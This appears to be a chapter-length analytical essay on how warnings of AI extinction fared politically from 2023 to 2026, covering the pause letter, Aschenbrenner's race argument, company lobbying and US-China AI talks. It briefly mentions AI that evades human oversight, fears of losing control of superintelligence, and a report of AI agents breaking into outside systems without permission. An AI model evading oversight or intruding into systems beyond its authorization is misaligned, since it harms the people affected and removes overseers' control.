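No major AI company announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its planned competitor to GPT-4, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. The Future of Life Institute had suggested that the companies might privately want a pause but feel unable to stop while others continued. If so, they faced much the same problem as rival states, but a government could have solved it within its own country by imposing the same limit on every company there.

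This explanation is plausible but generous to the companies. Executives could sign the extinction statement without losing customers, whereas the pause would have delayed their next product. Altman's support for licences is better evidence that he would accept limits, although critics pointed out that licences could also keep out smaller competitors. At the Security Council, Clark acknowledged the risk of "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and said that governments needed to be able to test AI themselves to avoid it.

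Some researchers rejected the appeals because they thought the appeals focused on the wrong dangers. The first work cited in the pause letter's notes was a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days, all four had publicly objected to the letter. They wanted people to focus on harms companies were already causing, such as worker exploitation, the spread of false information and the concentration of power. The institute replied that it shared these concerns and that people could work on both problems.

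Before the Bletchley summit, more than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals made a similar complaint to Sunak. They said the summit had marginalized the people most affected by AI and given too much influence to a few companies. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, report the same criticism from scholars, who argue that warnings about a speculative future use up money and political attention that regulators need for present problems.

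The official record of 2023 gives this criticism limited support. Most speakers at the Security Council spent far longer on disinformation, bias and autonomous weapons than on extinction. Biden's order dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, and the AI Act was mostly about existing uses of AI. Bleak forecasts did not push present harms out of these texts. The criticism fits Bletchley better, because the British government built the summit around the most advanced models. It may also be true of research funding or news coverage, which can't be judged from laws and speeches.

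Bareis and colleagues say that the narrative of catastrophic AI is already "materializing in policy decisions", and cite von der Leyen's use of the extinction statement as an example. Her speech is good evidence that the claim had become respectable, but it does little to show that policy had changed, since people worried about present harms could also support most of the measures she asked for.

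### A request too small to test the theory

The extinction statement did well by the looser test of acceptance. A British prime minister and the president of the European Commission repeated it within five months, and the American and Chinese governments signed a declaration about catastrophic harm. This met the organizers' own goal of opening up discussion.

The statement's signatories did not ask for an extraordinary measure, so the stricter test does not apply to it in the usual way, and it does not fit Sears's definition of macrosecuritization failure very well. The pause letter is a clear case of that failure, because its signatories named a danger to humanity and asked for a specific, exceptional response, which neither companies nor governments gave them.

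Why it failed is harder to establish. American fear of China would have been a strong argument against a long pause, but few governments weighed one in their public replies in 2023. Sunak thought the danger was unlikely to be close, Mozambique wanted better evidence, and Russia's delegate said the unknowns outnumbered the knowns. Companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to continue. Doubts about the danger and these commercial interests could explain the failure even without competition from China.

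No government in 2023 proposed that the United States and China jointly limit their most advanced AI systems, whereas in 1946 the American and Soviet governments had each proposed terms that the other could refuse. A real test of whether rivalry defeats the humanity framing would have required a proposal for a joint limit, with inspections and a duration long enough for a country that cheated to take the lead.

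## How extinction arguments became arguments for winning the race

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling future AI systems at OpenAI, published a 165-page series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. Like the signatories of the 2023 appeals, he thought people might soon build machines far more capable than themselves and fail to control them, and he concluded that the United States should build them first.

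Other writers have linked winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) with averting existential risks. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from a Marine Corps press, calls for a war philosophy that would let the "Free World" do both.

### From a shared danger to a race

The argument usually has five steps:

1. Very capable AI will be decisive, so whoever has it first can dominate everyone else.
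2. Somebody will build it, whatever any one country does.
3. The worst outcome is that a hostile rival builds it first.
4. No agreement to hold back would last, because cheating would pay too well.
5. The responsible country therefore needs a lead, part of which it can later spend on slowing down and making the technology safe.

Anyone who accepts the last step thinks racing lowers the chance of catastrophe, because a country with a long lead has time for precautions that a country in a close race doesn't. In the earlier inequality, this makes *c*, the amount racing adds to that chance, negative. The right-hand side, *c* × *K*, where *K* is the loss from catastrophe, is then negative too, so the state races however large *K* is. A warning about extinction raises *K*, which strengthens the case for racing.

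Whether *c* is negative depends on how likely the plan is to work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the United States doesn't speed up and China draws level, 5% if the United States gains a long lead and spends it on safety, and 30% if it speeds up but fails at either step. Racing then reduces the danger only if the plan has more than a 40% chance of working. With a 60% chance of gaining the lead and a 60% chance of then spending it on safety, the plan has a 36% chance of working, so racing slightly increases the danger. If a treaty could cut the danger to 10%, the plan would need more than an 80% chance of working to do better.

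### Aschenbrenner's version

*The Free World Must Prevail*, the central chapter of the series, begins with military power. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won a ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq at least 20,000. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let a country destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy could use them, for example by finding its submarines.

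He thought China was behind but had a clear path to catching up. It could make good enough chips, build power stations faster than the United States, and steal algorithms from American companies with poor security. He argued that a Chinese victory might be permanent, because robot soldiers and police would never rebel. He wrote that he did not know the Communist Party's intentions, but pointed to its record of mass surveillance and its detention of a million Uyghurs.

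He also took the common danger seriously. He thought that new means of mass death were the greatest existential risk from AGI, and that developers might need to pause for six months at a critical moment to make sure they could control their systems.

But he called a safety treaty "fanciful" because governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand what they could lose by coming second. A footnote gives the best version of this objection. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so a few hidden ones would have made little difference. A ban on superintelligence would be more like complete nuclear disarmament, where one successful cheater could dominate everyone else. This agrees with the historical cases, in which limits on weapons succeeded when cheating offered no decisive lead.

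Aschenbrenner instead wanted the United States and its allies to get about two years ahead of China. They could then use part of that lead for safety research. Once it was clear that they would win, they would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and offer it a share of the peaceful benefits, in return for limits on its AI. He thought a lead of only two months would leave them no time for caution.

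In the closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he called this position "AGI Realism" and summarized it in three tenets: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up". He called the safety risks real but "manageable", and dismissed an indefinite pause as "clearly not the way", mainly because Xi Jinping might get AGI first.

### Where each step can fail

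Winning the race to superintelligence may not be decisive. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* contrasts Aschenbrenner's picture of a single powerful oracle and army with "intelligence on tap", which thousands of industries would combine with their own tools. A lead in that kind of AI would be valuable but might not let one country dominate the rest. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* similarly considers it unlikely that either the US or China will keep a large enough lead to spread its values unchallenged for long.

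Aschenbrenner's own account weakens the claim that somebody will build AGI anyway. He wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese government woke up to AGI, which implies that it had not yet done so. The United States would therefore have been starting a race, and a crash programme costing trillions of dollars would be hard for Beijing to miss. Aschenbrenner expected China to notice anyway as AI improved and companies grew rich from it. That is plausible, but China might respond differently to commercial success than to an American military project.

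Some critics think the race is largely fictional. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the United States and China are not really racing currently, and that private American interests have used talk of a race to attract resources and justify lighter regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites both him and Garrison Lovely, who in 2024 accused "China hawks" of manufacturing an arms race.

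The step about the worst outcome compares a Chinese victory with a catastrophe that kills everyone. A permanent dictatorship would be terrible, but people would survive it. Superintelligence that nobody could control would be no safer in American hands. The step makes most sense if the winner can probably control what it builds. Aschenbrenner thought this likely if the winner had enough time, which is probably his main disagreement with people who want a pause.

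Aschenbrenner also believed that the leader in the race could dictate terms, and wrote that nuclear non-proliferation was "the only path that's been shown to work". History does not support him well. The Soviet Union did not accept the Baruch Plan in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, and the two governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once both had large arsenals. He could reply that superintelligence would give its owner a much larger advantage than a few atomic bombs did. But a larger advantage would also give the losing country more reason to attack before it was too late, and he accepted that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous".

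Finally, a country that gets a lead may not use it to slow down. The United States started the Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, American intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project continued. A government may also not know that it is ahead. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed they were on the wrong side of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, when in fact the United States was ahead.

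### A forecast that readers can act on

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028, much as it had taken charge of the atomic bomb. He called this claim "not normative, but descriptive". But he also gave advice, writing that if a government project was inevitable, "earlier seems better".

Soon after the essays appeared, a critic applied Sears's theory to them and argued that they could help create the dangerous world they described. The critic counted 31 mentions of "national security" and 6 of "humanity". Of the 7 uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity. Aschenbrenner worried most that China or another adversary would steal an AI system able to do AI research. On this reading, the essays present China as the existential threat and the United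 States, or the free world, as the thing to protect. If American officials accept that framing and start a crash programme, China has a reason to start its own, and the essays' forecast comes true.

The critic also questioned whether a government could slow down once it was ahead. To win money and emergency powers for the project, officials would have to persuade everyone that national survival depended on supremacy in AI, and then persuade the same people that it was safe to slow down.

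Aschenbrenner may believe that China is the greater danger. Someone who thinks that researchers can solve the problem of control in a year or two, but that a dictatorship with superintelligence might last forever, should worry more about the dictatorship. Such a person has not misunderstood the warning about extinction or used it as a pretext.

He also seems to have thought that an American victory would protect everyone. He wrote of a duty to serve "the free world—and all of humanity". This resembles what Buzan and Wæver called inclusive universalisms, whose believers want their creed to benefit the whole world. The critic accepted that this was not simple nationalism but argued that such beliefs can produce the same policies, as they did in the Cold War.

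Another objection concerns the use of Sears, who defines macrosecuritization failure as a response too weak to reduce the danger. The critic wrote that national security framings are therefore dangerous by definition if they lead to such failure. A reader objected that a definition can't prove facts about the world, and the critic conceded that the point was badly worded. The argument depends on whether the national security framing *causes* the weak response. The ten historical cases give only limited support for that, since how much states had to give up for the remedy fits the outcomes better than rivalry does.

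So far the forecast has not brought about the project. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard of the essays' predictions, found that by May 2026 most of the technical and infrastructure forecasts it examined had come true, gained support or stayed on track, but most of the political proposals had not. The AI companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the United States had loosened its export controls. Some of the deadlines run to 2028, so this is only moderate evidence against the charge of self-fulfilling prophecy. The essays may still have encouraged others to talk about a race, but their influence is hard to separate from other pressures on Washington in that direction, including the National Security Commission's reports.

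### What the companies asked for

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and the major AI companies replied. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article, quotes several of their submissions:

- OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state laws on AI could weaken national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead.
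- Google described a "global AI competition" and asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models.
- Amazon argued that "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve national security.
- Anthropic supported maintaining American dominance and asked for fewer barriers to rapid deployment, but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

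In the quoted passages, OpenAI, Google and Amazon argue from competition and national security and don't mention extinction, although Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement less than two years earlier. Companies had used rivalry to argue for lighter regulation before, without needing to invoke a danger to humanity. Abiri cites the argument, in notes Mark Zuckerberg prepared for a 2018 Senate hearing, that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

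Anthropic's leaders have come closer to Aschenbrenner's argument. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI would soon pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to American national security, but that a pause would only hand power to adversaries. In a January 2025 essay, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its strong R1 model, he defended chip controls as a way to ensure that the United States, not China, would lead.

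Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, makes the fullest case. It warns that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic wants the United States to lead China by 12 to 24 months, and thinks safety talks with China would go best if the American advantage were large. To get that lead, it proposes tighter chip controls, action against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones, and faster adoption of AI in democracies.

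The paper also objects to the word "race", because it implies a finish line, and instead describes an ongoing contest for advantage. This may be more realistic than Aschenbrenner's picture, but it makes it harder to carry out the plan of giving up part of a lead later to be more cautious. Aschenbrenner expected a moment when one side had clearly won, whereas a government in a contest that never ends can always find a reason to keep its whole lead.

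### The costs of winning first

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the race, and summarizes it as "win first, tidy up later". The belief makes sense only if a lead will last, the rules slow companies down enough to matter, and being first improves security more than rushing harms it.

Abiri's strongest evidence is on how quickly leads disappear. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of competing models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and received $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points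 to 0.3 in a year, but that probably exaggerates how far China had caught up, because the top models were by then close to the maximum score.

Anthropic instead blames the small gap on loopholes in the chip controls and the copying of American models, both of which the government could stop. It also cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Aschenbrenner would add that a lead of a few months could be enough once AI systems were improving themselves. Abiri's figures are therefore good evidence that a lead will not last by itself, but weaker evidence that no policy could preserve one.

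Abiri argues that good regulation often helps innovation, but much of the research behind this claim is about environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI. Even if the claim holds for AI in general, abolishing a particular safety test that delays a model by two weeks would still gain two weeks.

Both governments make the sacrifice when each points to the other. Abiri notes that China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI in 2023. But China kept security assessments and strict content controls, and Abiri acknowledges that scholars have to infer Beijing's intentions from public statements. The pattern fits the United States better than China.

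*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) examines who decides how much danger is acceptable. It starts with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. The 5% chance of extinction over twenty years in the earlier example comes to an average of 2,500 deaths a year per million people, or 25 times Starr's limit.

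Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have taken over society's part in deciding how much risk to accept. These groups justify a high level of risk by citing a supposed arms race and speculative existential dangers. They also use terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", much more loosely than engineers do, so a system can appear to have met a standard that nobody has applied. Khlaaf and Myers West predict that this will lead to military AI that makes deadly mistakes or that an enemy can hack, which would weaken the United States against China. Lower military standards could then spread to civilian systems.

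Khlaaf and Myers West usefully explain how the race argument can lower standards, but they are less convincing about the people who make it. They describe the arms race and existential risk as a "pretense" for faster adoption, but many people who warn of extinction want slower adoption, including the signatories of the pause letter. Their critique also conflicts with the one based on Sears's theory. That critic wanted governments to take the danger to humanity more seriously, whereas Khlaaf and Myers West consider it speculative.

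### Pretext or conviction

Co-optation can be a cynical pretext, but a sincere believer can ask for exactly the same policies. Few private records are public, so the evidence for telling the two apart has to come mostly from behaviour:

| Question | Suggests a pretext | Suggests conviction |
|---|---|---|
| What does the speaker ask for? | Only things that benefit the speaker | Some things that cost the speaker money or freedom |
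| When did the speaker reach this conclusion? | Before the danger came up | After considering the danger |
| When would the speaker slow down? | At some unspecified later time | At a stated lead or warning sign |
| What happens when the rival falls behind? | The speaker finds a new reason to hurry | The speaker spends some of the lead |

Aschenbrenner had money at stake, but he seems more likely to have been moved by conviction than by self-interest. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) notes that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, and he wrote in his closing chapter that betting heavily on Nvidia in early 2023 had been "great". A national programme to buy chips would have helped such investments, but a person who sincerely expected superintelligence would probably have bought the same shares. He also gave an example of when to slow down, admitted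 that he had almost certainly got important things wrong, and wanted the government to take control away from the companies.

The evidence on Anthropic is mixed. Chip controls hurt its Chinese competitors and do it little harm, but government testing could delay its own models. In the passages that Abiri quotes, OpenAI, Google and Amazon mostly asked for lighter rules. They didn't appeal to a danger to humanity, so the passages are better described as ordinary lobbying in the language of national security than as co-optation.

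Altman's shift is the hardest to explain. Two years after calling for licences, he asked senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". By then his company had much more to lose from strict rules, which suggests self-interest. But Chinese models had also come much closer to American ones, and someone who had always feared both extinction and a Chinese victory might have changed his mind because of that.

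## What governments did after 2023

Governments are easier to judge than executives because they publish their laws, orders and declarations, and it is clear whether a rule is binding. Deciding whom an act was meant to protect takes more judgement. The table's entries on that question are based on the wording of each act and the reasons officials gave for it.

| Date | Act | To be protected | What it bound |
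|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments on the most advanced AI | People everywhere | Sixteen companies, by their own promise |
| August 2024 | EU's AI Act enters into force | Health, safety and rights in the EU | Companies selling there, by law |
| November 2024 | Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons | Both nations, and in effect everyone | Nothing enforceable |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's executive order | America's lead | Nothing; it ended a duty to report |
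| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | America's lead | Federal agencies |
| July 2025 | China's proposal for a world AI body | Access for developing countries | Nothing |
| August 2025 | UN scientific panel and dialogue | Humanity, largely as users of AI | Nothing |
| September 2025 | California's law on the most advanced AI | The public | Large developers, by law |
| September 2026 | US-China dialogue and incident channel | Each nation, from a misunderstanding | Both governments, to keep talking |
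| September 2026 | White House accord | The public | Six companies, by their own promise |
| November 2026 | US chip rule | America's lead | Suppliers of advanced chips, by law |
| November 2026 | Trump-Xi understanding on military AI | Both nations | Nothing in writing |

Only three of the twelve put a legal duty on companies. Since August 2025 the EU has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Both are ordinary laws that fall far short of a moratorium, and neither the EU nor California is a great power by Sears's test. The third, the chip rule, is stricter because it can block a transaction altogether, and one great power made it to hold back another.

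### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Three more summits followed Bletchley. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. On paper this was a conditional moratorium, which was closer to an extraordinary measure than anything governments had accepted at Bletchley. But each company set its own thresholds, and nobody could enforce them.

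Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to work on shared thresholds for AI risk. They gave AI that evades human oversight as an example of what might cross such a threshold. China took part in the meeting but did not sign the agreement.

At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries and organizations, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that contained little about catastrophe. The United States and Britain refused to sign, Britain partly because it thought the statement dealt too lightly with national security. The French government had dropped the word "safety" from the summit's title, and President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI there.

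US vice-president JD Vance told the Paris audience he had come to talk about opportunity. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned against partnerships with authoritarian governments, which fits the national security framing, but he spent much of the speech complaining about European regulation of American companies. Great-power rivalry explains only part of the speech, because an ally's privacy rules are not a military threat.

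Nearly ninety countries and organizations, this time including both the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration after the New Delhi summit of February 2026. The Indian hosts wanted wider access to AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

The number of signatories roughly tripled between the Seoul and New Delhi summits, while the subject moved from dangerous capabilities to growth and access. Rivalry may have contributed to this, but the hosts mattered too. France wanted investment, India wanted technology, and each could choose the agenda at its own summit.

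### Washington under two presidents

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum that made American leadership in AI a security goal. The accompanying rules also forbade agencies to remove humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. The following month, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that people should keep control of such decisions. This commitment was new for China, but the United States gave up nothing, since it had already made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022.

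At the Lima meeting, the United States agreed with China on a common danger. Three days later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence, which Congress did not do. In early December the Biden administration tightened its restrictions on China by limiting sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. Of these three steps, all taken within about two weeks, only the chip restrictions were binding.

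On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. That ended the duty to report the training of very large models.

Domestic politics and leaders' beliefs fit the timing of the repeal better than the distribution of power does, as with the American position on climate in the Security Council. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of the repeal, but the Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. China was as much a rival in December 2024, under the previous president, as it was in January 2025.

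Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. In February Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime and leave bias aside. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose remit included assessing foreign AI systems. That autumn it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones.

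It is fair to say that the American body shifted its focus from humanity to the nation, as its new name suggests. Despite its own new name, the British institute kept testing models, and that summer it launched a fund for research on keeping AI under human control.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025, entitled *Winning the Race*, plainly framed the technology as a matter of national security and opened by presenting the United States as in a race for global dominance in AI. Yet it also called for agencies to test advanced models for help with weapons, tighten checks on orders of synthetic DNA, and fund research into controlling AI systems. Someone who feared for humanity would also want these measures. They survived because officials could justify them as protection for Americans, which is how Lewis-Jones thinks such measures have to succeed. Officials could not justify a limit on how capable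 the models became in the same way, and the plan contained none.

Trump's chip policy was also less consistent than the title of his plan suggested. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip though not the newest, to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the American government. The same month he ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court. Commercial interest explains both decisions, while a wish to help American companies beat China could explain only the order.

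### Beijing and the United Nations

On 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat. He warned mainly about being shut out of AI, which he said could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. An organization that spread the technology would not oblige China to slow down, and it would bring customers to Chinese companies and help China win friends abroad.

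A month later the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. Guterres had suggested both the climate panel and the atomic energy agency as models in 2023. Governments followed the climate panel and limited the new panel to civilian AI, which excluded the uses of most interest to the great powers' armed forces. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, including the United States, voted against.

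Chinese officials have since presented the UN as the proper centre of AI governance. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, repeated the point on 28 September 2026 and added that China was ready to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). UDN's *中荷外長會晤 雙方認可有必要開展人工智慧國際合作* describes a joint statement in November in which China and the Netherlands backed multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN. The Netherlands has an unusual hold on China's chip supply, and because of American pressure the Dutch company ASML still cannot sell its newest chip-making machines to China.

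It is hard to know what China would accept from a UN body with the power to inspect its laboratories. American opposition has spared Beijing from having to decide, much as American terms spared Moscow in 1946. China's diplomatic support for the UN is real, but it is weak evidence that its leaders see AI as a threat to all humanity.

### The appeals of 2026

The companies' leaders asked for more in 2026 than they had in 2023. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" argued for slowing down, and on 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

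This was a considerable change for Amodei, who had told senators in 2023 that a pause would hand power to adversaries. It is also evidence against the idea that companies warn of danger only to get lighter rules. Reuters reported that OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation three days before the essay appeared. Still, the two companies committed only to the evaluators, a step each could take without waiting for a competitor or China.

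On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. According to the Associated Press, they told the Council that AI could be a risk to everyone, whereas Anthropic's representative there in 2023 had not mentioned extinction.

Trump had already answered. Axios reported by 14 September that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", a remark carried by CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). He gave several reasons over the following weeks, and they do not all support the same theory:

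- He wanted to preserve American leadership. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on a speech by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, recalls this as Trump's reason in September for being reluctant to add guardrails.
- He did not accept the danger. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.
- He was thinking of the money. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

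Sears's theory predicts the first reason. The second or third could have been enough on its own, even without a rival. The second is the same half-belief that the 2026 article on the atomic bomb found in Truman.

The first reason also has a problem. Trump said in November that the United States was leading "by a lot". Aschenbrenner's argument for racing depended on a leader who, once comfortably ahead, would give up some of that lead to be more cautious. Trump believed he had such a lead, but he declined when the heads of the leading companies asked him to use it that way. One case can't settle whether others would do the same, but this is the closest that argument has come to being tested.

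Trump did agree to a smaller measure. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. NDTV Profit reported that he called it "morally binding", but it had no legal force. It partly met Amodei's request for outside scrutiny but did not meet his request for a slower pace. Governments have now responded to demands for limits several times by promising procedures instead.

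The appeals reached some legislators. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November about people losing control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, reposted it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her post was clearly a securitizing move, but it shows only that one member of Congress supported the idea.

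### Talks with China during the race

While Trump was refusing to slow AI down at home, his officials were negotiating with China about it. Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met. After the visit, both governments confirmed the line and a regular dialogue.

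*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' announcements. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents, but neither government promised to limit anything. The White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text kept "AI". The next exchange was due by November in one announcement and in November in the other.

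American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without a joint result. The new series began shortly before Xi's visit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first dialogue took place under the two countries' trade consultations. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* names the heads of the delegations as Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier. Trade negotiators were thus put in charge of a danger that some AI developers compare to nuclear war. Using existing meetings may have made it easier to start talking, but it could also allow the next trade dispute to stall work on AI safety.

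The incident line is meant for cases such as one country's AI agents breaking into the other's computer systems. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems without permission. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked what would happen if American agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, or the reverse. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asked what counts as an incident and who would answer the line.

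In this example, a working hotline would stop one nation from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for much the same reason, and both kept building missiles. A government can want a hotline just to protect its own nation from a mistaken attack, without putting humanity above the nation.

The next leaders' meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss keeping human judgement in command. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a chip rule took effect on the day the leaders met,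 and links the harder line to a scandal at Nvidia that month. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi still met Trump.

Xi told Trump that their countries should work together against AI's safety risks and always keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent announced on television the next day that the two presidents had gone further, agreeing that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should never carry out major military actions on its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

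If it holds, the agreement goes beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in general but no limit on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation once. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

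Both armed forces also have reasons to stretch the definition. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. Frudd reports that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September to expand the use of AI and drones. Both plans are compatible with a promise to keep a human "involved", provided that the person acts quickly.

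UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date for the exchange due by that month. On 24 November, the caption to a Caixin article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as planned. The article, by Gilad Abiri, who also wrote about "Regulation Sacrifice", proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the meeting took place, and neither government is known to have published a result by early December. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen is the only exchange on AI that month that both sides have confirmed took place.

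The United States and China kept up other contacts. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists two rounds of military talks in November on crisis communication and unsafe encounters at sea. Trump and Xi were about to meet for the fourth time that year.

### How far this fits Sears

By Sears's definition, the appeals have still failed, because nothing governments did comes close to removing the danger the appeals describe. His explanation also fits the measures they took. Bessent said in the same interview that the United States "must stay ahead" and that its own laboratories were the best defence against Chinese models. When Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, he added that "whoever wins SI wins". Both men talked about a shared risk and then returned to the race, with no sign that they saw a contradiction.

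The three states that Sears counted as great powers even met in Shenzhen, apparently for their first three-way summit, where Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration. The Korea Times lists UN reform, nuclear risk reduction, energy supplies and international courts among the declaration's subjects, but not AI.

Official contact on AI grew as the competition did, even under a president who disbelieved the warning. That fits less well with the idea that fear of a rival drives out fear of a common danger, which would predict less contact. Bessent explained the talks by saying that keeping a human in charge of major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". He meant it as reassurance, but it's also a good description of the measures rivals can agree on. Neither side expects to win by letting a machine start a war. Similarly, neither superpower expected refrigerants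 to help it win, and Washington didn't expect biological weapons to do so either.

A defender of Sears can rightly reply that governments give up little by talking, and that he was explaining why there was no sufficient response. But this means that rivalry between great powers blocks, at most, the measures that would make one of them give up a lead, not cooperation on AI in general.

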